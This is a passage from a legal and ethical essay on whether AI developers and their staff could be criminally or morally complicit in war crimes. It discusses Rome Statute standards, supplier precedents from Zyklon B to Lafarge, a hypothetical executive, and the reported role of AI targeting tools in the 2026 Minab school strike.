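Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute instead sets a purpose standard, in wording that resembles the American Model Penal Code's. It covers a person who aids, abets or otherwise assists "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime", including by providing the means. Taken literally, it would not cover a merchant who sells poison to a murderer and knows exactly what it is for, but cares only about the money.

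Lawyers disagree about whether to take the statute's purpose requirement literally. On the strictest reading, the helper must want the crime to succeed. On a milder reading, the helper need only intend his own act of helping, so the merchant meets the requirement if he meant to give the murderer the means to kill, even if he did it for money. Others would let judges infer purpose whenever a person goes on helping with full knowledge of the crime, which brings the statute close to customary law.

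The Bemba judges held that the accused must aim to facilitate the offence, and that knowing the help will assist the principal is not enough. Judges may still use that knowledge as evidence of purpose. The ruling leaves room for the milder reading, because it concerned the aim of the help and not whether the helper hoped for the result. Under the Rome Statute, judges must also interpret unclear definitions of crimes in favour of the accused, so it is risky for a prosecutor to rely on Article 25(3)(c) alone against an indifferent supplier.

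Hassan and Osman argue in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility* that people who provide the means for crimes committed with autonomous weapons are highly likely to be responsible under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute. But the provision mentions providing the means only as an example of assistance, and the supplier must still act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A company that sells an army a targeting system for ordinary commercial reasons does not necessarily have that purpose.

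### Contributing to a group's crime

Prosecutors at the ICC can also use Article 25(3)(d), which covers anyone who "in any other way" contributes to a crime by a group of people acting with a common purpose. The contribution must be intentional, and the contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or purpose, or know that the group intends to commit the crime. A supplier who knows of that intention can therefore be guilty without sharing it.

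The ICC used this provision to convict Germain Katanga in March 2014. Katanga led a militia in Ituri, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose fighters attacked the village of Bogoro in February 2003 and killed many of its civilians. Prosecutors had charged him as a principal, but late in the trial the majority of the judges told the parties that they might instead treat him as a contributor under Article 25(3)(d), and they convicted him on that basis. They found that he had helped plan the attack and obtain and distribute the weapons for it, that this gave the militia a military superiority it would otherwise have lacked, and that he knew the fighters meant to attack civilians. The court sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

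Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert dissented, objecting to the late change in the case against Katanga and to the finding that he had contributed to the crimes. An opposing force had a garrison in Bogoro, so weapons for the attack also served a military purpose. Her objection resembles the reasoning in Perišić, and a developer's lawyers would surely repeat it. Both sides dropped their appeals, so the Appeals Chamber never settled the matter.

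In Katanga the judges required a significant contribution, meaning one that affected whether or how the crime happened. ICC judges had explained the need for some threshold in an earlier decision, in 2011, when they declined to send Callixte Mbarushimana, an official of a Rwandan rebel group, to trial. They observed that without one, every landlord, grocer and utility provider who dealt with a group known for its crimes could be liable. Such a threshold is the legal answer to the worry about the power company that supplies an army's headquarters.

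Coco considers Article 25(3)(d) potentially important for AI. His example is a technology supplier who provides or maintains an AI system for a client, aware that the client intends to use it for criminal activity. This includes engineers who keep a system running after delivery. The provision applies only if there is an identifiable group of people with a common purpose. A military command that has adopted a policy of unlawful strikes could be such a group, but a machine or a single officer who loses his temper is not.

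The ICC tries people, not companies, so the accused would have to be a particular executive, manager or engineer. It can try citizens of countries that have not joined, such as the United States and Israel, for crimes on a member state's territory, and it treats Palestine as a member. Iran is not a member, so the court could not try those citizens for a strike there unless Iran accepted the court's jurisdiction or the Security Council referred the matter.

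### How courts have judged suppliers

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that distributed Zyklon B, a cyanide-based pesticide, to customers that included the SS, which used it to kill prisoners at Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the firm's technician Joachim Drosihn for supplying the gas "well knowing" that it was for killing people. They argued that Zyklon B was lawfully and widely used against lice and other vermin, and that they had known of no other use.

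The court gave no written reasons, so the best guide to its reasoning is the advice of the judge advocate, the lawyer who instructed it. He told the court that the prosecution had to prove that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied the gas, and that the accused knew how the SS was using it. He did not ask whether the accused wanted anyone to die. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and the British hanged both.

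The court acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate had asked whether there was any evidence that Drosihn could influence or prevent the delivery of gas to Auschwitz. If he could not, knowing how the gas was used could not make him guilty. Many engineers in AI companies are in a similar position, because they may learn what an army is doing with a model long before the board does but have no say over the contract. An engineer who personally tunes the model for unlawful strikes has less in common with Drosihn, because the tuning is itself a contribution.

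Two years later, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted directors of the chemical company IG Farben who had sat on the board of the firm that controlled the production and sale of Zyklon B. The judges found that large shipments to concentration camps did not prove these men knew what the gas was for, since crowded camps also needed a great deal of pesticide. The case involved the same product and the same murders as Tesch's, but the verdicts differed because the prosecution proved knowledge only in Tesch's case.

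Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The textile industry uses the chemical in dyeing and printing, but it can also be converted into mustard gas in one step. Iraq did this and used the gas against Iran and against Kurds in Iraq. Van Anraat claimed he had believed the chemical was for textiles. In 2005 a court in The Hague found that he had known it was not, convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The appeals court raised the sentence to 17 years, and the Dutch Supreme Court cut it to 16.5 because the proceedings had taken too long.

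The courts acquitted Van Anraat of complicity in genocide. The trial judges considered the attacks on the Kurds genocide, but could not find that he had known that the Iraqi leaders intended to destroy the Kurds as a group. He knew that his customer was making chemical weapons and would use them, which was enough to convict him of complicity in war crimes. An AI executive who knew that an army was bombing families unlawfully, but not that its leaders meant to destroy a people, could receive the same split verdict.

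Lafarge, a French cement company, paid armed groups to keep its factory in northern Syria open during the civil war. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted the company and several former managers of financing terrorism and violating international sanctions. The defendants had argued that they knew nothing of the groups' terrorist activities. Justice Rapid Response's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Terrorism in Syria* reports payments of 5.5 million dollars and prison sentences of 18 months to seven years. *War and business* reports that Christian Herrault, a former deputy director, received five years, partly for leading negotiations with Islamic State.

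Some of Lafarge's money paid for safe passage for staff and supplies. But more than 1.6 million euros went on raw materials from quarries that Islamic State controlled, according to The Financial Express' *French cement maker Lafarge found guilty of financing jihadists in Syria*. The managers also said they kept the plant open out of concern for their Syrian workers. The court called this a pretext for decisions taken "exclusively in the financial interests" of the company, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *An unprecedented verdict*. The court still denied the workers compensation, because it held that individuals cannot be victims of terrorism financing.

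The April verdict was for financing terrorism, which is a separate offence from complicity in atrocities and can be proved without tying the money to any particular killing. French judges are still investigating Lafarge for complicity in crimes against humanity. In 2021, France's highest criminal court held that an accomplice to such crimes need not share the principal's intention. Knowingly paying millions to an organisation with an exclusively criminal purpose can be enough, even if the payer's motive is commercial.

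That ruling weakens the argument that selling to everyone on the same terms is innocent. But the judges were describing Islamic State when they wrote "exclusively criminal", a phrase that recalls Perišić. A national army also defends its country and guards its borders, so a court that read the phrase as a limit would require more than a payment or a general contract to find an army's supplier complicit.

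In the most closely watched case, Swedish prosecutors accuse Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, former chairman and former chief executive of the company once known as Lundin Oil, of complicity in grave war crimes in southern Sudan. Prosecutors say the company asked Sudan's government to secure a potential oilfield, knowing this would mean seizing the area by force, ThePrint reported when the trial opened in 2023. The army and allied militias then bombed and killed civilians there. The defendants sold the army nothing, and their alleged help was the request itself. If the court accepts that theory, a company could become complicit through what it asks an army to do for it.

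The Swedish indictment alleges that the men made these demands even though they understood, or were at least indifferent to, the unlawful way the army and militias would fight. Swedish law treats some forms of indifference to a known risk as intent, a less demanding standard than the tribunals' requirement of knowledge. Both men deny the charges.

The trial ran until 28 May 2026 and was the longest in Swedish history, according to *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused in Sudan*. The prosecution argued in closing that the company's operations were intertwined with the conflict (*Prison sentences sought for the two Lundin executives*). On 30 October, the court announced that it was moving the verdict from 3 December to 17 February 2027 because it needed more time to write the judgment (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in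 Sudan*, 2026). Per E Samuelson, a defence lawyer, said that anything but a complete acquittal was unthinkable (Johansson, *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, 2026).

### Applying the law to people who supply AI

Courts convicted several of the suppliers in these cases even though their goods had lawful uses. Van Anraat sold thiodiglycol, which is used in dyeing textiles, Tesch sold Zyklon B, which was a working pesticide, and Taylor supplied ammunition, which is lawful in war. A language model's lawful uses, such as summarising contracts, would likewise not protect an executive who knew that an army was using the model for crimes.

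A model's effect on a particular strike is harder to trace than a chemical's, unless the army or the company kept logs. So a prosecutor would probably charge the supplier with aiding the campaign rather than a particular strike, as in Taylor's case, and would need evidence that unlawful strikes were part of how the campaign was fought.

Coco's test case is an intelligence officer who oversees a surveillance system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. The officer recognises that the system is biased and could be misused, but thinks national security justifies using it. The government then uses the flags to round people up. Coco concludes that the officer may have aided and abetted the crime against humanity of persecution, depending on whether the applicable law requires purpose.

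Coco's officer might not meet even the knowledge standard, because the officer knows of a "concrete potential for misuse" but not that the government will persecute people. The judges in Blaškić required awareness that a crime would *probably* follow. An official who sees a real but modest chance of abuse is reckless, and customary law does not clearly punish reckless aiding. The ICC is stricter, and Coco reports that it has generally required a high degree of certainty about the criminal outcome, which is harder to prove when AI systems are unpredictable.

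People who build or run a system can become principals if they participate more actively. Coco imagines a general who deploys a targeting system that mistakes civilians for fighters. A data analyst hides its false positives and a software engineer overrides its safeguards, both working intentionally with the general. Each makes an essential contribution to a plan that is virtually certain to result in a crime, so all three are co-perpetrators. This is a remote possibility for most developers, because co-perpetration requires a common plan with the people who order the strikes.

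A targeting model also differs from a chemical because it suggests what to do. International law punishes instigation, which means prompting another person to commit a crime, and a prosecutor might try to charge a developer's staff with it. Coco applies instigation to an engineer who deliberately codes a social media algorithm to spread incitement against a minority. The instigator must know that the prompting will influence the perpetrator, and it must actually do so. Prompting someone who had already decided to commit the crime is not instigation. Target recommendations may well influence officers, but a developer's staff rarely know enough about a particular recommendation to be guilty of instigation.

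Large companies pose another problem because the people who know how a customer uses the product often don't decide whether to supply it. Suppose an engineer sees in the logs that the customer is uploading lists of family homes, a sales manager knows that the customer is an air force at war, and the chief executive signs the contract knowing neither fact. Together they have the knowledge that liability requires, but a court that tries individuals cannot simply combine what each of them knows. This favours companies that keep bad news from senior managers, though a court may ask whether those managers deliberately avoided it.

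The precedents so far concern bullets, chemicals, money and oil, but international lawyers have begun to consider AI. Villar Orero (2026), in *Contemporary accomplices*, considers whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute. The ICC prosecutor's draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes covers helpers as well as perpetrators and expressly includes AI, according to Rethinking SLIC's *The easy way out*. A working group of the ICCBA, the association of lawyers who appear before the court, complained that the draft lumped AI together with other cyber tools and asked for separate definitions. Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt accessory liability and command responsibility rather than make people strictly liable for what AI systems do.

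### One executive under each standard

Suppose an executive named Keller runs the defence division of an AI company whose model ranks targets for an air force. In March a liaison officer tells her that the air force has a policy of bombing the homes of low-ranking militants at night, when their families are home. Its commanders know that the civilian deaths are clearly excessive, and they choose the homes from the model's list. Keller is appalled and writes to a colleague that she hopes the bombing stops. But the contract is worth 200 million dollars, and in April she renews it and assigns engineers to keep the model running. In May the air force bombs forty homes from the list, and a court later finds that the commanders committed war crimes.

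The help had a substantial effect on these crimes because the commanders picked the homes from a list that Keller's company kept up to date. The verdict then depends on the mental element.

| Mental standard | What the prosecutor must prove about Keller | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Article 25(3)(c), strict reading | She wanted the bombings to succeed | Not guilty |
| Article 25(3)(c), milder reading | She meant to help with the bombings, whatever her motive | Uncertain |
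| Article 25(3)(d), knowledge branch | She contributed intentionally, knowing that the commanders meant to commit the crime | Guilty |
| Customary law | She knew that her help assisted the crime | Guilty |
| Acceptance of a known risk, as in Dutch law | She saw a considerable chance of the crime and went ahead | Guilty |

Her email to the colleague shows that she didn't want the families to die, which helps her defense under the strict reading. But it also proves that she knew they would die, which hurts her defense under every other reading.

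The outcome under the milder reading is uncertain because Keller could argue that she meant to help with the air force's lawful strikes and only foresaw the unlawful ones. That argument would be less convincing if the model did nothing except list homes. It would fail if she had ordered her engineers to switch off a filter that flagged houses with children in them, since that change would have no use except to make the unlawful strikes easier. She would then have had the purpose of facilitating those strikes, even if she still cared only about the contract.

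Her lawyers could also use the Perišić test in her defence, although it belongs to the conduct element. They would argue that the model supported a whole air campaign and that nobody at the company had directed it at the homes. After Taylor and Šainović, a court applying customary law would probably reject that argument.

Now suppose the liaison officer never spoke to her, and she had only read newspaper reports of unlawful strikes by the same air force. The reports did not make clear whether the strikes were policy or whether the model had played any part. She would not be guilty under either reading of Article 25(3)(c), and probably not under Article 25(3)(d) either, because she did not know what the commanders intended. Under customary law, a conviction would depend on whether the reports had made her aware that further crimes were probable. A Dutch court could still convict her if it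 found that she saw a considerable chance of such crimes and accepted it.

No standard would make Keller an accomplice to a war crime if the commanders had honestly believed that the homes were empty barracks.

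## Can a developer be complicit when no one committed a war crime?

A person can be an accomplice only if someone else, the principal, has done wrong. Under criminal law, the deadliest known strike on civilians in the Iran war may have had no such principal. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The officers who planned the strike apparently thought the building was part of a naval base.

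### What happened in Minab

The school building had once been part of the neighboring Revolutionary Guard naval base, which was a lawful target. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, describes how the school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up, the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Commercial satellite images showed these changes, and the school had had an online presence for years. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the Pentagon's target records, still listed the building as military. Officers at the American command for the Middle East reportedly took their coordinates from that record without checking it against newer images.

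Teachers had just heard that the war had begun and were sending pupils home when the first missile struck. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, collected testimony that staff then led some children to the prayer room and phoned their parents, and that the next missile hit that part of the building. Airwars counts at least two missiles, and Just Security three.

The death tolls also differ. Early Iranian reports gave 168 dead. In April the Minab prosecutor revised this to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. The school taught both girls and boys, with the boys on the ground floor, though press accounts often call it a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

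The missiles were almost certainly American, because they were Tomahawks, which no other country in the war is known to operate. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military inquiry found American forces likely responsible. When reporters asked President Trump about the strike in June, he had not read the Pentagon's report but said "I don't think it was us" (AP, 2026).

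### What investigators reportedly found

Bloomberg gave the fullest account of the causes in September 2026, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan (2026) summarises that account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, listing flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. A French article on the same investigation, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, identifies the AI system as Palantir's Maven and adds that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

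Those findings do not fully support Erfan's headline, because over-reliance is human behavior and was one of several causes. Semafor's March headline, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, was nearly the opposite, yet the two accounts are compatible. Reviewers who had an old record and did not compare old satellite photographs with new ones had little reason to doubt that the building was military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an earlier failure that did not involve AI, in which an analyst's 2019 note about the school never reached the targeting database.

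Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

Claude's role is even less clear. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) describes Maven as using Claude and other tools to generate and rank targets. But a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News (*Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*) that Claude was used extensively in Iran but did not draw up target lists. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target.

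Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg in June that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He called the strike terrible, but said the military's use of Claude had not violated the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objects that he could not know whether the military had kept to that principle without knowing what Claude had done. Amodei could answer that he knows how Maven works in general, and that a person has to order every launch. That would show that somebody approved the strike, but not that they looked carefully at the target.

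The Pentagon has had most of the answers for months. Lawmakers say that the officer in charge of the review submitted a first version in April and that the Middle East command then held on to it, according to KEYT. In July, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect a release before the 3 November elections, though the report was nearly finished (relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026)). The findings were still secret on 26 November, as O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

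There is strong evidence that a working school stood there and that American missiles destroyed it, but the list of causes comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. The legal analysis depends heavily on what the officer who approved the target saw on the screen, and nobody outside the government knows what that was.

### Why a mistake may leave no crime to assist

The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to *intentionally* direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind. The mistake need not be reasonable, though a court is less likely to believe that the accused made an unreasonable one. If everyone in the chain thought the school was a naval building, nobody intentionally attacked a civilian object.

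The strike may still have broken the rules of war. Just Security argues that attackers have not done everything feasible to verify a target if they rely on a record many years old for a fixed building that anyone could check from above. It also considers the strike, on its face, a breach of the rule of distinction because the building was civilian. The American military reads that rule more leniently and accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful.

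The conclusion could differ for later missiles. If an officer learned after the first impact that children were sheltering inside, and had time to stop the next missile but did not, the mistake would no longer excuse him. If the military had programmed all the missiles in advance and nobody reassessed the target, this would again be a failure to take precautions.

Prosecutors cannot easily avoid the problem by charging a commander, because the Rome Statute makes both military and civilian superiors liable only for crimes their subordinates committed. If the subordinates made an honest mistake, there is no crime for which the commander could be liable. Just Security also doubts that commanders here knew of a violation or consciously disregarded clear signs of one. The Statute applies that test to civilian superiors, but it holds military commanders to the stricter standard of what they should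 have known.

American military law offers a more promising charge, dereliction of duty, which can rest on negligence. Prosecutors would have to prove that a particular service member had a duty to update or check the record and failed to do it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. The offence covers only people in uniform, so it is of little use against a software company.

If no one committed a war crime, a developer cannot be an accomplice to one, however much its executives knew or its model contributed to the harm. A developer who deliberately causes a mistaken attack can still be guilty of a crime. If an engineer secretly altered a targeting tool to label schools as barracks, officers who attacked a school because they believed the label would be innocent, and the engineer would be a murderer rather than an accomplice.

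Coco similarly argues that an autonomous weapon that picks out and attacks a school, without any person intending this, has not committed a crime, because only people can. Nobody can therefore have aided a crime by the machine, and a prosecutor would have to show that a person committed a crime by building or deploying the weapon. Amodei's principle that a human makes the final decision may protect civilians, but it has the awkward side effect of making the developer's complicity possible, because there is then a person who can commit the crime.

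### Is recklessness enough?

An officer may suspect, without knowing, that a building is a school and attack it anyway. Courts have disagreed about how to treat such an officer. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The judges held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians attacks them "wilfully". The Rome Statute instead uses the word "intentionally", and ICC judges have generally read its rules on intent to exclude recklessness.

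| What the officer believed | Breach of the rules of war? | War crime under the Rome Statute? | War crime under the Galić standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonably thought the building was military | Disputed | No | No |
| Carelessly thought it was military | Yes | No | No |
| Saw a serious risk that it was a school | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Knew it was a working school | Yes | Yes | Yes |

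Jens David Ohlin, an American legal scholar, defended the narrower rule in a 2013 article, *Targeting and the Concept of Intent*. A commander who bombs an ammunition factory often foresees that civilians nearby may die, and the proportionality rule permits this if the expected deaths are not excessive. If accepting that risk counted as attacking civilians, the commander would be guilty of a war crime for a lawful strike.

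This is a good reason not to punish every foreseen death, but it is weaker in a case like Minab, where the doubt was about what the target was. The proportionality rule does not permit attacking a building that might well be a school. A court could punish recklessness about the nature of the target without punishing the commander in the ammunition factory example.

Some evidence suggests recklessness in Minab. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts (summarized in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If that is right, the mistake was less innocent than the first accounts implied. But ignoring a warning that a record is old is less reckless than ignoring a warning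 that the building is a school.

The pace of AI-assisted targeting makes this gap more important, because someone who approves many strikes can be almost certain that some will hit civilians by mistake, yet have no particular reason to doubt any one target. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an officer approves 1,000 strikes from old records, and one in 200 of the recorded targets is now a civilian building. Each strike has a half-percent chance of hitting a civilian building, and a court might well not consider it reckless to approve any one of them. But the officer should expect to hit about five civilian buildings, and if the errors are independent, the chance of hitting at least one is more than 99 percent.

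Even under the Galić standard, a customer's recklessness alone would not make the developer an accomplice. Under the knowledge standard, the developer would also have to know of the recklessness. Merely knowing that its software contained old records would probably not be enough. A company would come much closer to meeting the standard if it saw users repeatedly dismiss warnings that a site was probably a school and kept the system running for them.

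### Accountability gaps

Lawyers call it an accountability gap when people die unlawfully and nobody is criminally responsible. Kevin Jon Heller, a specialist in international criminal law, and Marta Bo, who co-wrote the SIPRI briefing on the military AI industry, have debated how such gaps apply to military AI. Bo published a reply to Heller in 2025.

A sceptic can point out that the gap is much older than AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 passengers. According to O'Connor, investigators blamed human error by the ship's overwhelmed crew. No court convicted anyone of a war crime for either attack. On this view, criminal law deliberately leaves honest mistakes unpunished, and a mistake made using software deserves no harsher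 treatment than one made using a paper map.

That seems right about any single mistake, but AI could make blameless-looking mistakes more common. An intelligence agency keeps the record, an integrator's software displays it, a model may rank it, and an officer approves it, with the people at each step assuming that someone else has checked it. Just Security suggests that a system like Maven may have "laundered" an old error into the strike plan by giving it a false air of analytical confidence.

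If a developer can be complicit only when someone else commits a war crime, the law perversely protects the maker of a convincing but wrong system better than the maker of a visibly unreliable one. The more trustworthy a tool looks, the easier it is for an officer to say that he honestly relied on it, and the less likely it is that he committed a crime the developer could have aided.

Lowering the mental element to recklessness would close part of the gap by covering officers who saw the danger and proceeded anyway, but it would not cover an officer who truly believed the software's output. To convict that officer, the law would have to treat negligence as a war crime, and few lawyers want to imprison soldiers for mere carelessness.

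### Lawful killing in an unlawful war

There may also be no war crime because the attackers followed the rules of war, which are the same for both sides. If a pilot bombs a barracks occupied by enemy soldiers in a war that his government had no right to start, he has not committed a war crime, so the company whose model listed the barracks as a target has not aided one.

Starting such a war can be the crime of aggression, which the Rome Statute defines as the planning, preparation, initiation or execution of an act of aggression that manifestly violates the United Nations Charter. Only a person in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it. The statute applies the same restriction to accomplices, so an executive who supplies the invading army cannot be guilty of aggression unless he also holds such a position.

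The restriction has a practical purpose. If every soldier in an unlawful war were a criminal just for fighting, soldiers would have less reason to spare civilians or take prisoners. Prosecutors would also have to decide which of the millions of people who pay for, equip and feed an army to charge.

The American tribunals at Nuremberg tried directors of Krupp and IG Farben for aggressive war and acquitted them, but Heller argued in a 2007 article, *Retreat from Nuremberg*, that those tribunals would have convicted private businessmen who had helped to shape or influence the policy of aggression. He criticised the test of control or direction, then still a draft, because hardly any businessman could meet it. An AI executive who lobbied for a war and helped to plan it might have met the older "shape or influence" test, but one who only sold software to the army would have met neither test.

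Iran's ambassador to the United Nations has called the American and Israeli attacks of June 2025 and February 2026 wars of aggression, as O'Connor reports. The ICC is unlikely to rule on that claim. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the court, and it has no jurisdiction over aggression by nationals of non-member countries unless the Security Council refers the case. The United States can veto a referral.

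Moral philosophers are divided about soldiers who fight by the rules in an unjust war. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), holds that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill one another, and that responsibility for the war itself belongs to the leaders. Jeff McMahan rejects this in *Killing in War* (2009). A mugger does not gain a right to kill his victim because the victim fights back, and McMahan thinks the same holds for soldiers who defend their country against an unjust attack, so killing them is wrong even if it is legal.

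If McMahan is right, a supplier to the unjust side of a war is in a much worse position morally than legally, because it shares responsibility for nearly every killing by that side, including the strikes on barracks. The difficulty Kutz's theory had with a lone officer's crime also disappears, because the wrong is the campaign itself. Even on Walzer's view, a supplier may be complicit in the leaders' decision to start the war.

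McMahan allows that many soldiers have excuses, because they are young, under orders and ill-informed. Companies have weaker excuses, because they employ lawyers, can usually decline a contract without anyone going to prison, and can read the arguments for the war before renewing a contract. They can still be reasonably mistaken about whether the war is justified, particularly in its first days, when a government may cite secret evidence of a threat.

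### What remains without complicity

The United States is responsible for what its forces did in Minab whether or not any officer is guilty of a war crime. Under a rule that dates from 1907, a state that breaks the laws of war must pay compensation where the case demands it. A state can also be responsible for more than its soldiers are. In 2018 the United Nations Human Rights Committee took the view that a state that kills people by committing aggression violates their right to life, which would cover even deaths that the rules of war permit. These obligations are hard to enforce against the United States because no international court can hear a claim against it without its consent.

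A developer may also be negligent itself, even if no one it assisted is guilty of a crime. The question for Palantir would be whether a competent maker of targeting software would have shown the age of each record prominently, or withheld old records until someone had checked them. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing records with public services such as Google Maps so that a person could review any discrepancies. For Anthropic, the first question is whether Claude contributed to the strike at all. Civil law determines whether the victims' families could sue over any of this.

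The Pentagon may never have asked for such checks. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". The military then shares the blame, but the supplier is still partly responsible. A company that knows its software will speed up the use of old records can foresee the result, and can offer the check without being asked.

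A developer can also be morally complicit when no one committed a crime. Lepora and Goodin's formula includes how bad the principal's wrong was, but not the principal's guilt. Officers who dismissed warnings therefore did something wrong, and others may have contributed to it, even if no court would convict the officers. If the officers had checked everything they reasonably could, a supplier would have much less wrongdoing to be complicit in.

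In Kadish's example, a police officer who leaves his gun in a playground is to blame because he saw the danger and could easily have avoided it. A supplier would be in much the same position if it sold an army a faster way to produce targets, knowing that the army had cut the staff who check targets for civilians.

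## What must a developer know, and must it find out?

A company that supplies an army may know only that the army is fighting a war, or it may know which house the army will bomb tonight. Most AI developers know something in between. Whether a court could convict a developer of aiding a crime depends largely on what its managers know, but its moral blame also depends on what they could have found out.

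### From a customer at war to a particular strike

Suppose a company's model ranks targets for an air force and has a substantial effect on the strikes. The company's managers could have any of four degrees of awareness of the air force's crimes.

| What the managers know | Example | Enough for aiding and abetting under customary law? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer fights wars | The air force is bombing a neighbouring country | No |
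| A pattern of abuses | UN investigators have documented repeated unlawful strikes by the air force | Only if the managers realise that more such strikes are probable and that the model helps with them |
| A type of crime | An officer has told them that the air force uses the model to pick family homes to bomb unlawfully | Yes |
| A particular attack | They have seen tonight's list and know that the first house is full of children | Yes |

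Under the rule in Blaškić, managers can be liable without having seen a target list. The difficult cases arise when managers know of a pattern of abuses. Past crimes make future ones more likely, but how likely depends on whether the army has changed its orders or punished anyone.

The managers also have to know both that the customer commits crimes and that their product helps it do so. A manager who knows of an air force's crimes from UN reports, but believes that it uses the company's model only for payroll, lacks the knowledge that the law requires. So does an engineer who knows that the model ranks targets but believes that all the strikes are lawful.

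Timing matters too. If the managers learn in June that their model helped with a massacre in May, they did not knowingly help with the massacre, but they do know about it when they renew the contract in July.

Moral theories mostly require less knowledge than courts do. Lepora and Goodin treat a helper who could and should have known like one who did know, and Kadish thinks recklessness could be enough. On either view, managers are to blame for some of what follows if they know of a pattern of abuses and keep supplying the army without checking what it does with the product.

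### Wilful blindness and "should have known"

Managers who suspect that their product is being used to cause harm have an obvious reason not to investigate. Courts call it wilful blindness when someone deliberately avoids confirming a fact they strongly suspect. In 1976 an American appeals court upheld the conviction of Charles Jewell, who had driven a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell said he had seen the compartment but hadn't known what was in it. The court held that someone who is aware of a high probability that he is carrying drugs, and avoids checking so that he can deny it later, knows enough to be guilty.

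The US Supreme Court stated the test more exactly in 2011 in a patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*. A Hong Kong company had copied a French rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to search for patents, without telling the lawyer about the copying. The court borrowed from criminal law and required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Someone who merely runs a known risk does not meet the test, and neither does someone who should have known but didn't.

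The fryer case is relevant to AI suppliers because large companies often respond to allegations by hiring lawyers to review them, and such a review can clear a company only of wrongdoing that the lawyers had a chance to find.

International law is less settled. Under the Rome Statute, a person has knowledge if they are aware of a fact, or aware that a result will normally follow from what is happening, but the statute does not mention people who avoid finding out. An ICC prosecutor would probably present this avoidance as evidence that the accused already knew.

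A person "should have known" about a crime if they didn't suspect it but would have if they had taken reasonable care. Criminal courts rarely convict accomplices on this basis, because someone who never suspected a crime has not chosen to help with it. International law makes an exception for military commanders who should have known of their troops' crimes, because commanders have control over their troops that a supplier does not have over a customer's pilots.

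Outside court, people often blame one another for ignorance. In her 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance*, the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He means well, but he would have known of the danger if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Most people would say he is to blame for something, but it is harder to say whether he is to blame for the injury or only for not reading the journal.

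Another philosopher, Gideon Rosen, argues that we can blame someone for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance goes back to a moment when they knowingly did wrong, for instance by skipping a journal they knew they should read. He thinks such moments are so hard to identify that we should seldom be confident in blaming people. That doubt is less of a problem with companies, which decide in writing who will review a contract, what the reviewers may look at and what happens to staff complaints. Anyone with access to the records can often find when somebody chose not to ask.

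### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's work for the Israeli intelligence division Unit 8200 is the best-documented case for testing these distinctions. The work mainly involved cloud storage, though the Israeli military also bought AI services such as translation.

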